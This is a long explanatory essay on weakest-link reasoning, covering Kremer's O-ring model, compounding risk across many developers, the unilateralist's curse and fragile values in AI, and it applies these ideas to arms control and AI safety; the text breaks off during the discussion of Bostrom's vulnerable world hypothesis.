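# When a Single Failure Ruins a Cooperative Project: Weakest-Link Reasoning and High-Stakes Technology

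## The argument and the ways contributions combine

Weakest-link reasoning concerns joint efforts in which the poorest contribution decides the result for everyone. Economists developed it in the early 1980s as part of the theory of public goods, which are benefits that people receive whether or not they paid, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Common examples are flood defences, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. Engineers see the same pattern in machines that stop when one part breaks. Writers on arms control and advanced AI face a version of it when they ask how much cooperation between states or companies is enough.

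One answer to that question is very demanding: nearly everyone has to cooperate nearly perfectly. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. In some joint efforts, one contribution cannot make up for another.
2. With many participants or parts, at least one failure is likely.
3. Nobody can undo the failure or try again.
4. The participants' own incentives do not bring everyone up to the standard needed.
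5. So cooperation short of near-perfect is not enough.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If a strong participant can cover for a weak one, a few failures hardly matter, and if people can repair the damage, they can also learn from it. If self-interest already leads everyone to meet the standard, near-perfect cooperation will come about without special effort. The later sections test these steps in order. "Not enough" can mean that imperfect cooperation leaves a serious chance of ruin, or that it is worthless. Even if all the premises are true, they support only the first, milder claim.

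### Hirshleifer's island

How much damage one failure does depends on the combination rule, which determines how separate contributions produce the shared result. Economists call it the social composition function. Sandler (2006) applies the idea to defence, where the choice of rule changes the policy advice on sharing the burden of an alliance, fighting terrorism and curbing the spread of weapons. Textbooks usually start from the summation rule, under which the shared result is the total of all contributions. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* points out that many public goods do not fit this rule because the contributions are complements (each needs the others), not substitutes.

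The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the point in 1983 with a story about a low-lying island called Anarchia, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The sea may rise, and each owner chooses how high to build a dike along their own stretch of coast. Suppose four owners build to three metres and a fifth builds to one. A two-metre surge would come in over the fifth dike and flood all five plots. Raising the other four dikes to five metres would not prevent this, because extra height helps only on the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets.

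To work out what the owners will actually build, we look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant would gain by changing only their own. Suppose four friends cannot start dinner until the last one arrives. If each expects the others at nine, none of them gains by turning up alone at eight, so everyone arriving at nine is an equilibrium. Everyone arriving on time at eight is also an equilibrium.

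The island has the same structure. Brooks reports a two-player version from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Contributing costs each player 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. So each gains 1 if both contribute, a player who contributes alone loses 1, and both stay at 0 if neither contributes. Both contributing is an equilibrium, and so is neither contributing. In a third equilibrium, each player in effect tosses a coin, so the dike gets built only a quarter of the time. The Hirshleifers think sensible players will settle on contributing, since they both prefer it. A later section describes experiments that test this prediction with minimum-effort games, in which players pay for their own effort and the lowest effort in the group sets the reward.

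Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a fuller version, with computer systems in mind. Participant i gains vᵢ if the system works and bears a cost of cᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability of success, P(x), rises with effort x, but each further unit adds less. If i's effort alone decided the outcome, i would stop when the expected benefit of one more unit equaled its cost, vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. Under the weakest-link rule, each participant matches the others' effort only up to that stopping point. Every common level of effort from zero to the lowest stopping point is therefore an equilibrium, and the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the highest of these levels. Under the summation rule, by contrast, the participant with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the rest free ride, benefiting without contributing.

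This is a problem for the premise about incentives. On the island, an owner gains little by free riding, because skimping floods their own land too. Varian finds that when participants are identical, the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever the group's size. If they act one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did, the bad equilibria disappear.

The incentive problem returns when participants differ. If the cost of effort varies randomly among them, a larger group will tend to include someone with a higher cost, so reliability falls as the group grows. The problem also returns when participants distrust each other, or when one of them can gain by falling short, as competitors in a race can. Many accounts of the incentive problem don't distinguish weakest-link problems from summation problems. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist,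 Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and states may underinvest in AI safety because they bear the costs themselves while others share the benefits, and because they can hope to rely on other people's precautions. This explains a summation problem well, but it explains less when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that the developer would also suffer. Underinvestment then has to be explained by unequal stakes, mistaken beliefs about the risk, or competition.

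Brooks has a more basic complaint, which is that the island does not obey the weakest-link rule. An owner who distrusts the neighbours can build a wall around their own plot. If two owners split a square island down the middle, each has a coastline equal to two sides of the square. The more nervous owner can dike that coast, add an inner wall one side long, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The inner wall also protects the neighbour, who then needs to dike only their own coast. Together they build five side-lengths of dike, where a joint scheme around the coast would need four. Cooperation saves them the cost of the inner wall, but both can stay dry without it.

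Brooks also disputes several other standard examples of weakest-link problems. In theory, wartime convoys moved at the speed of the slowest ship, but they left behind ships with engine trouble, and the Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on its speed. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. Early rope bridges held when one strand snapped.

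I would not be right to call these quibbles, and neither do they sink the rule.

They narrow the first premise to cases in which no participant can buy separate protection at a bearable price. Smallpox is a better example than the island. According to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in Resources, eradication needed the active cooperation of every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him. Rich countries had separate protection in the meantime because they could vaccinate their own populations, but the vaccine was costly and carried dangers of its own. If the effort in Somalia had failed, they would have had to keep paying for vaccination indefinitely, but they would still have had a defence.

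### The same contributions under different rules

Deflecting an asteroid is the opposite case. It follows the best-shot rule, under which the shared result equals the largest contribution. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that a single successful interception protects everyone, and one country's failed mission doesn't reduce the benefit of another's success. The article in Resources states confidently that a country facing extinction would pay for the mission alone if it had to. A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* casts some doubt on this, because leaders would rather another capable country paid. Econ Focus likewise notes that free riding may be worse for best-shot goods, although participants in Hirshleifer's experiments with Glenn Harrison gave more to every type of public good than simple theory predicts.

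The table below applies five rules to one invented set of contributions. Each contribution is the share of a required standard that a participant meets. Four participants reach 0.9 and the fifth reaches 0.1. The last two columns change one thing at a time.

| Combination rule | Four at 0.9, one at 0.1 | The four improve to 1.0 | The fifth improves to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (total) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
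| Average | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Weakest-link (smallest) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Best-shot (largest) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multiplicative (product) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The average is a respectable 0.74, so average compliance figures can mislead when the weakest-link rule determines the outcome. Under the multiplicative rule, the result is the product of the contributions. One very low contribution reduces the result about as much as it does under the weakest-link rule, but everyone's small shortfalls reduce it too. Five participants at 0.9 produce only 0.59. Michael Kremer's model of production, the subject of the next section, uses this rule.

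Real cases often fall between these rules. Hirshleifer describes a family of rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add up the results. If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. With intermediate weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, the fifth participant's drop from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the group's result by 46 percent, compared with 18 percent under summation and 89 percent under the weakest-link rule. Sandler's slides for UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, include a "weaker link" rule of this intermediate kind, as well as a threshold rule, under which contributions achieve nothing until there are enough of them.

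A large project can also contain several rules at once. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied Barrett's classification to superintelligent AI in a future where governments lead its development. It treats the technical problem of controlling such a system as a best-shot good, like asteroid defence, since one country could solve it for all. It classes keeping any country from seizing the benefits for itself as "mutual restraint", along with nuclear non-proliferation. Treating control as a best-shot good seems too hopeful, because a method discovered by one laboratory protects everyone only if every developer able to build a dangerous system uses it, which brings back the weakest-link rule.

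### Four meanings of "a single flaw"

A fatal flaw is a failure of one participant, part or term that by itself destroys most of the value of the whole. Writers apply the idea to at least four situations, and a remedy for one may not help in another.

A participant may cheat, meaning that it knows the standard and could meet it but gains by falling short. In the pure island case, participants have little reason to cheat. The temptation is much stronger when the cheat wins a prize that the others do not share, as in the AI Impacts scenario where a government that controls superintelligent AI could use it for its own country or its political allies. Verification, which means checking that the other parties comply, and penalties mainly address this problem.

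A careless participant, by contrast, wants the project to succeed but overlooks something or finds it harder to be careful than the others do. Varian finds that strict liability, which makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was, does not work in general under the weakest-link rule. A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets the standard of due care at the best level for the group, and anyone who falls below it pays for the other side's losses. Meeting the standard is then an equilibrium. Other equilibria remain, but the published standard gives people a natural level to settle on. The rule depends on a court and a solvent defendant still existing after the failure, so it is a poor fit for the worst disasters.

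A component may also fail when everyone involved has been honest and careful. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives power grids, oil pipelines and computer networks as systems in which the loss of one component may disable the whole. Cary Deck and Roman Sheremeta add complex production processes to the list. Fines don't prevent mechanical failures, so engineers rely on inspection and spare capacity. If an attacker is looking for the weak component, though, failure can't be modeled as random, and the defender has to guard every component because the attacker needs to disable only one.

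Finally, the agreement itself may lack a necessary term or contain a mistaken one. The article in Resources, written after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, finds this fault in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Canada was failing to comply, with emissions more than 30 percent over its limit, but the climate responds to total emissions, so one country's excess of that size was not fatal. The treaty's terms were a bigger problem. China had joined without any duty to cut its emissions, and the United States had stayed out. According to the article, global emissions would have kept rising even if the United States had ratified the treaty and every party had complied perfectly.

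## When one bad part spoils the whole

The first premise of the argument is that in some joint efforts one contribution cannot make up for another. The best-known formal model of this comes from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which begins with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because one of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer also notes that garments with slight imperfections sell at half price, and that a company with a well-designed product and sound accounts can still fail because of bad marketing.

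### Kremer's production function

Kremer imagines a firm whose product requires n tasks, each done by one worker. Worker i's skill, qᵢ, is the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, and it lies between 0 and 1. The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another, so the average share that survives all n tasks is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The rest of the formula gives what the firm would make if nobody erred. B is the output per worker when every task goes perfectly and the firm has one unit of capital, such as machinery. With n workers, that comes to nB. Extra capital raises output by a factor of kᵅ, where k is the amount of capital and α is a number between 0 and 1, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. Expected output is therefore

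E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB.

Suppose a product needs 100 tasks, and each worker has a 99 percent chance of doing the task properly and otherwise ruins the product. The probability that all 100 tasks succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Hiring more workers of the same standard does not help, because in this model two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. With better workers, who each succeed 99.9 percent of the time, the probability rises to about 90 percent.

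The symbol q covers two very different kinds of worker. A worker with a q of 0.99 might ruin one product in a hundred, or might take 1 percent off the value of every product. If a product needs a hundred workers of the first kind, it has a 37 percent chance of being perfect and a 63 percent chance of being scrap. With a hundred of the second kind, it is always worth 37 percent of its full value. Kremer's firms care only about the average, so they have no reason to prefer either group. The difference matters a great deal for a project that nobody can repeat, because only the first kind of worker can introduce a fatal flaw, while the second kind causes small defects that accumulate.

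The model also explains why careful workers end up working with other careful workers. Suppose a product requires two tasks, and there are two careful workers with q = 0.9 and two careless ones with q = 0.5. If each careful worker has a careless partner, each pair preserves 0.45 of full value, and together the pairs make the equivalent of 0.90 perfect products. If like works with like, the pairs preserve 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. A firm that already has one careful worker gains 0.36 by replacing a careless partner with a careful one, whereas a firm with two careless workers gains only 0.20 by replacing one of them, so the first firm can outbid the second for a careful worker. Kremer proves the general result by showing that extra skill in one task is worth more when skill in the other tasks is higher. He uses it to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries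 at retail banks, and how small differences in skill between countries could go with very large differences in income.

This sorting does little to reduce a shared danger. If q is each worker's chance of avoiding an accident, the chance that all four avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 20 percent, no matter who works with whom. Sorting raises total output because a spoiled product costs only the firm that made it. But if any accident would harm everyone, the careful pair is still exposed to the careless pair's accidents.

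Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can't save a spoiled item but can spot it before anyone wastes more effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers take the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more accumulated work.

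### What substitution changes

In much other work, one weak worker does less damage. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job to Kremer's economy. In this "foolproof" sector, which includes gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting, two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. A worker with q = 0.9 produces 90 percent as much there as a perfect worker. In an O-ring firm with two tasks, two such workers produce only 81 percent as much as a perfect pair, so they earn more by taking foolproof jobs. The best workers split between the two sectors until the pay is equal. Jones built the model to explain why differences in measured skill predict modest pay gaps within a country but very large gaps in output between countries.

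Collins argues in *O-ring and foolproof sectors* that an additional low-skilled worker need not make others less productive, because that worker can take a job in which mistakes only reduce efficiency. The organisers of a joint project have the same option if they control who does the work that a single mistake could ruin. A laboratory director usually has this control, but the parties to a treaty lack it when any state could create the danger by itself.

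Charles Jones, another economist, accepts that the parts of a production process depend on each other but objects to Kremer's formula. In *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (2007), he compares a rich country where workers never fail with a poor one where they succeed at each task half the time. If production takes five tasks, the rich country is 2⁵ = 32 times as productive. If it takes twenty, the ratio is more than a million, far beyond any real gap. Jones points out that a less extreme formula fits the O-ring story just as well, since output is still zero if any worker's skill is zero. This formula takes the nth root of the product of the n skills, so the rich country in his example is only twice as productive, however many tasks there are.

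In the previous section's invented project, four participants reached 0.9 of the required standard and the fifth reached 0.1. The plain product of these scores is 0.07, while its fifth root is 0.58. Both formulas give zero when any contribution is zero, but they differ in almost every other case. If q is a task's independent probability of avoiding total failure, taking a root makes no sense, because the probability that 100 tasks with q = 0.99 all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰. But if q measures how well people did their work, the plain product is only one possible assumption, and a severe one.

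Charles Jones lets how easily one input can replace another vary from case to case. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is 1, his rule is the nth root. As the elasticity falls towards zero, his rule approaches the weakest-link rule. At an elasticity of one half, the five participants would score 0.35.

People can also strengthen a weak link by moving resources to it. Jones discusses a sock factory in China, which needs cotton, knitting machines, electricity, licences and protection from theft. Suppose, for simplicity, that its output equals the lesser of its knitting and its power supply, and it has ten units of money to spend. A unit of money buys one unit of knitting but only a quarter of a unit of power, because the grid is unreliable. An equal split buys 5 units of knitting and 1.25 of power, so output is 1.25. Spending 2 on knitting and 8 on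 power gives 2 of each, which raises output by 60 percent. That is still far below the 5 the factory could have reached with a reliable grid. In Jones's account, rich countries have enough ways to substitute that potentially ruinous problems seldom ruin production, while in poor countries any one of several problems can doom a project.

A weak link can also hold back a result without destroying it. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the American economy as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Even if every task but one had unlimited output, the remaining task would still limit total output. In their simulation, the economy still grows, and growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060,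 once machines have taken over the last slow tasks.

The slow tasks in this model limit future gains, but nobody loses what they already have. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the same dependence means that deliberate damage to one link does great harm, as when someone misuses a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Only deliberate damage supports the first premise in the form the argument needs.

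### Was Challenger a single flaw?

The Challenger accident gave the theory its name but fits it less well than one might expect, because cold weather contributed to the seal's failure. Charles Jones attributes the loss of the shuttle and its seven crew members to the failure of "a single, inexpensive rubber seal". His later and fuller account, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes, includes the weather. The O-rings were rubber rings meant to seal the gap between two interlocking parts, and the investigators identified them as the key design flaw. Challenger took off in record cold, which made the rings brittle, and they leaked, causing the shuttle to explode.

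On this account, the disaster required both a seal that failed in the cold and a decision to launch in the cold. A ring that stayed flexible at low temperatures would have prevented it, and waiting for a warmer day presumably would have too. In Kremer's model, by contrast, a mistake in any one task is enough to ruin the product.

Suppose the engineers have a 90 percent chance of designing a ring that works in the cold, and the managers independently have a 90 percent chance of refusing to launch in weather too cold for the ring. The mission would succeed 81 percent of the time if it needed both groups to get it right, and 99 percent of the time if either were enough. In a real organisation, the second figure would probably be lower, because managers who do not know about a weakness in the design have no reason to wait.

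The shuttle's hardware came close to the weakest-link rule, since no other component, however good, could close a leaking joint. Cold weather also breaks the model's assumption that failures are independent, because it stiffens every ring made of the same rubber. A spare ring of that kind therefore gives limited protection against this common-cause failure. "One flaw" fairly describes the part that failed, but the people responsible had more than one opportunity to prevent the accident.

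### A future that everyone approves of

Philosophers have applied the same multiplication to the value of the long-term future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether a society that survives and grows rich would achieve most of the value within its reach, even if nobody seriously tried to bring about the best outcome. They define a "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly great" future as one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. They set the value of extinction at zero and measure value by choices between gambles, so a future falls short of mostly great if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain.

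Their test case, which they call common-sense utopia, is a society of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with nature restored on Earth. Its members approve of it and have most of what they want for themselves. It might still contain a grave moral error that they do not notice. Perhaps digital minds matter morally, and this society owns and uses them as people use software today. Most beings in the society could then have far worse lives than they might have had. Or perhaps the number of good lives matters, and the society has forgone nearly all the value it could have had because it stayed in one solar system.

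Views about wellbeing also conflict. If a good life requires knowledge and friendship, a future full of blissful but passive minds lacks almost everything of value. If only experience counts, a future of striving and achievement wastes resources that could have produced bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not claim to know which view is right, but they argue that no option is safe on all of them and that moral error is normal. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with practices, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, that often did not seem obviously wrong at the time. This history is good evidence that serious moral errors are common and hard to see, but weaker evidence that one such error removes most of a society's value.

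They offer a toy model to show how one bad part could spoil the whole. The value of the future is V = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ, where each X is a score for one thing that matters, such as happiness, autonomy or diversity. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each score averages 0.5, but V averages 0.5ⁿ, which halves with every factor added. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile then has a value of 0.034, which is only about 7 percent of the value at the 99.9th percentile (about 0.48), used here to stand in for the best feasible future.

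Much of the loss comes from multiplying middling scores together, so these figures can be low even when no single score is disastrous. Five scores of 0.5 produce a value of 0.03. Even if every score fell between 0.5 and 1, the average value would be only 0.75⁵, or 0.24.

Charles Jones's objection to Kremer also applies here. The table below compares the plain product with its fifth root. Both are zero whenever any factor is zero.

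| Five independent factors | Plain product | Fifth root of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.51 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Share of futures with at least half the 99.9th-percentile value | 1.5% | 41% |

Mostly great futures are rare if value is the plain product, but two in five futures qualify if value is the root of that product. Moorhouse and MacAskill could fairly reply that taking the root changes more than the units. They define value by gambles, so someone who prefers the root is less willing to risk a decent future for the chance of a splendid one, and therefore holds a different moral view. If so, the toy model illustrates a demanding moral view but gives no reason to adopt it.

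The mean of the plain product also depends on the assumption that the five scores are independent. If one cause, such as a society's willingness to think carefully about ethics, moved all five together, the mean would be 1/6, more than five times as high.

Their comparison with individual lives suggests a milder loss than the model does. They suggest that someone who is doing well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the most fortunate people. That is a large loss from one problem, but the person's wellbeing is still far above zero.

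### Which moral views are fussy

Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, fits the multiplicative rule well. The total is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of beings whose lives contain almost nothing good has almost no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if very few of the likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, though for different reasons.

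On some views, value rises in proportion to the resources people use well. A mostly great future must then use most of the resources within reach, and use them in close to the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

Other views set an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations, humanity's share is probably tiny. A short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so over the range that humanity can affect, value still rises almost in proportion to resources. A view avoids this result only if it applies the limit to the difference that humanity makes and sets it low enough for people to come near it.

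Even when value has an upper limit, which of two futures is better can depend on whether the limit applies to good and bad separately or to the good minus the bad. Suppose that x units of good have a value of x/(x + 1), which can never exceed 1, and that bad things count in the same way on the negative side. One future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 of good and none of bad. If the limit applies separately, the mixed future has a value of 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the other has a value of 5/6, or about 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the mixed future has a value of 9/10, or 0.90, and the other stays at 0.83, so the mixed future is better.

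The separate method is very demanding for large civilisations. Once their good things have brought them close to the limit, adding more cannot compensate for even a small proportion of suffering. Subtracting the bad from the good first is less demanding, since plenty of good can make up for some bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill still find it implausible. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a single happy solar system could raise the whole from no better than extinction to mostly great. They also worry that a view of this kind may favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad the future can be.

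These are real difficulties for the easygoing view, but the argument covers only moral views that can compare every pair of prospects and put numbers on the results. Someone who thinks that some futures are not comparable can reject the calculation from the start. A fussy view also doesn't imply that a flawed future is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that futures far short of the best could be wonderful in absolute terms, and that moral reflection or bargaining between people with different values might still lead society to the narrow target. They measure losses against an extraordinarily high standard, while people who negotiate over a dangerous technology are usually trying to avoid the worst outcomes. A future that counts as a severe disappointment in *No Easy Eutopia* could therefore be a complete success for those negotiators.

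### Fragile values in machines

Sixteen years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had made a starker claim. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but does not get bored, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind cares about the feeling of discovery or love but not about whether anything real lies behind it, so it enjoys discoveries that it never made. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one kind of omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every kind would be.

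Yudkowsky also explains why the loss would be permanent. Good things come about because someone who values them works to create them. If the only powerful mind doesn't care about novelty, no one able to restore it will want to.

Yudkowsky's examples avoid the objection to the toy model because each leaves out one value entirely. When one factor is zero, the plain product and its root are both zero. But the examples assume that the machine's error is an omission of this kind, and that the machine has enough power to make the error permanent. He defends these assumptions mostly in his earlier essays.

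In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace disputes both assumptions. Someone describing a face in words may forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has studied many faces produces something much closer to a face. Values that a machine learns from examples might likewise contain only small errors. Under the multiplicative rule, five factors at 0.9 still leave more than half the value, whereas one missing factor leaves nothing. Grace also doubts that an AI would take control suddenly. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can modify them and build new ones, and the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. She considers these empirical questions and says she has seen little analysis of them.

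A commenter on Grace's post questions the comparison with faces. A system that searches for the outcome its model of human morality rates highest would tend to find and exploit that model's faults. The model could be accurate about ordinary situations but badly wrong about the unusual ones the search would favour.

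## Many participants and the chance that at least one fails

The second step of the argument is that with many participants or parts, at least one failure is likely. In the earlier example of a product with 100 tasks, the 37 percent chance that every task succeeds leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one fails. More generally, suppose that each of n participants has a probability p of failing, independently of the others. One participant avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore

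1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Twenty developers of a dangerous technology who each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster together run an 18 percent risk of one. If each has a 5 percent chance, the risk is 64 percent. How many participants count as "many" depends on each one's chance of failing. At least one failure becomes more likely than not once the number of participants times that chance passes about 0.7, which takes about 70 participants at 1 percent each and about 7,000 at 0.01 percent.

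### Working back from an acceptable risk

A regulator would start from the other side, with the total risk R that society will accept, and ask how safe each participant has to be. Solving the formula for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n),

which is very close to R divided by n when R is small. To hold the total risk from twenty independent developers to 1 percent, each must stay near 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

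That figure applies when each developer runs the risk only once. If the developers run the same risk every year for T years, there are n × T chances of failure, so the yearly limit for each developer is lower still. The table shows the highest yearly risk each developer can run if the total risk is to stay at 1 percent.

| Developers | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
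| 5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

If twenty developers each accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster every year, the total risk is 10 percent after a decade, 39 percent after fifty years and 63 percent after a century. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a disaster almost certain eventually. The total can stay limited if the yearly risk keeps falling. For example, if the group's risk starts at 1 percent and drops by a tenth each year, the total never reaches 10 percent, however long the developers continue.

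Safety standards written for one developer at a time can easily miss the combined risk across developers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers present a structured argument that their system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a fixed period of use. They give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. If twenty developers each just met the 0.1 percent limit, the total risk would be about 2 percent per period and about 18 percent over ten periods. Clymer and colleagues also ask developers to check whether parts of a system that are harmless separately could cause a catastrophe together. The formula counts only separate failures, so any risk from such interactions would be additional.

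### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a problem that arises even when everyone means well. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the one who most overrates the action tends to take it. The winner's curse in auctions is a similar problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

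Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it does more harm than good. The actors don't know this, and each forms an estimate that equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor who goes ahead whenever the estimate is positive will make the mistake only if the error exceeds 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. In one of the paper's invented cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. With twenty actors, the chance is 97 percent.

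Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate, which decides what happens, moves further above the truth.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before acting. This works poorly when the dispute is about whether to publish dangerous information, because sharing the evidence may itself do the damage. People also often still disagree after a full discussion.

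People who cannot talk to each other can each correct for the curse by asking what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the most favourable in the group, as a careful bidder does at an auction. In the paper's example, the true value is uncertain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person alone should act on any positive estimate, but two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1.

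The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. People can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

The table applies several rules to five actors with the same errors as before. The first results column is for the action worth −1, and the second is for one worth +1.

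| Rule | Chance of taking the bad action | Chance of missing the good action |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 3% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All pool their evidence and use the average | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The last row is the reverse of the first. When everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse working in the opposite direction, and they mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any of which can block a resolution.

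The results for voting also depend on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to take an action can vote, the result may lean towards action, because some people chose not to develop the ability, thinking the action was a bad idea.

A harder objection is that deferring to the group can block very important good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted online, adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already restrain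 people, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might have gone worse if everyone had conformed. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that strong deference to authority may have offset the curse in earlier centuries, but that this deference may be weaker now.

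A commenter on the essay gives a better answer to the Ellsberg case. The model assumes that everyone is pursuing the common good, but many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their opposition was therefore poor evidence that the leak would do harm. The same is true of those who opposed Schindler and Tubman. This answer doesn't cover Semmelweis, whose colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live. But a doctor can try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it doesn't work. The case for deferring to others is much stronger for actions that nobody can reverse, such as Austin's release of rabbits.

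### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers actors who do not mean well and technologies that almost anyone could use. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

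His main example is an alternative history in which an atomic bomb needs only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In that history, a ban on physics would only have delayed the discovery, since scientists elsewhere would have made it too, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation.

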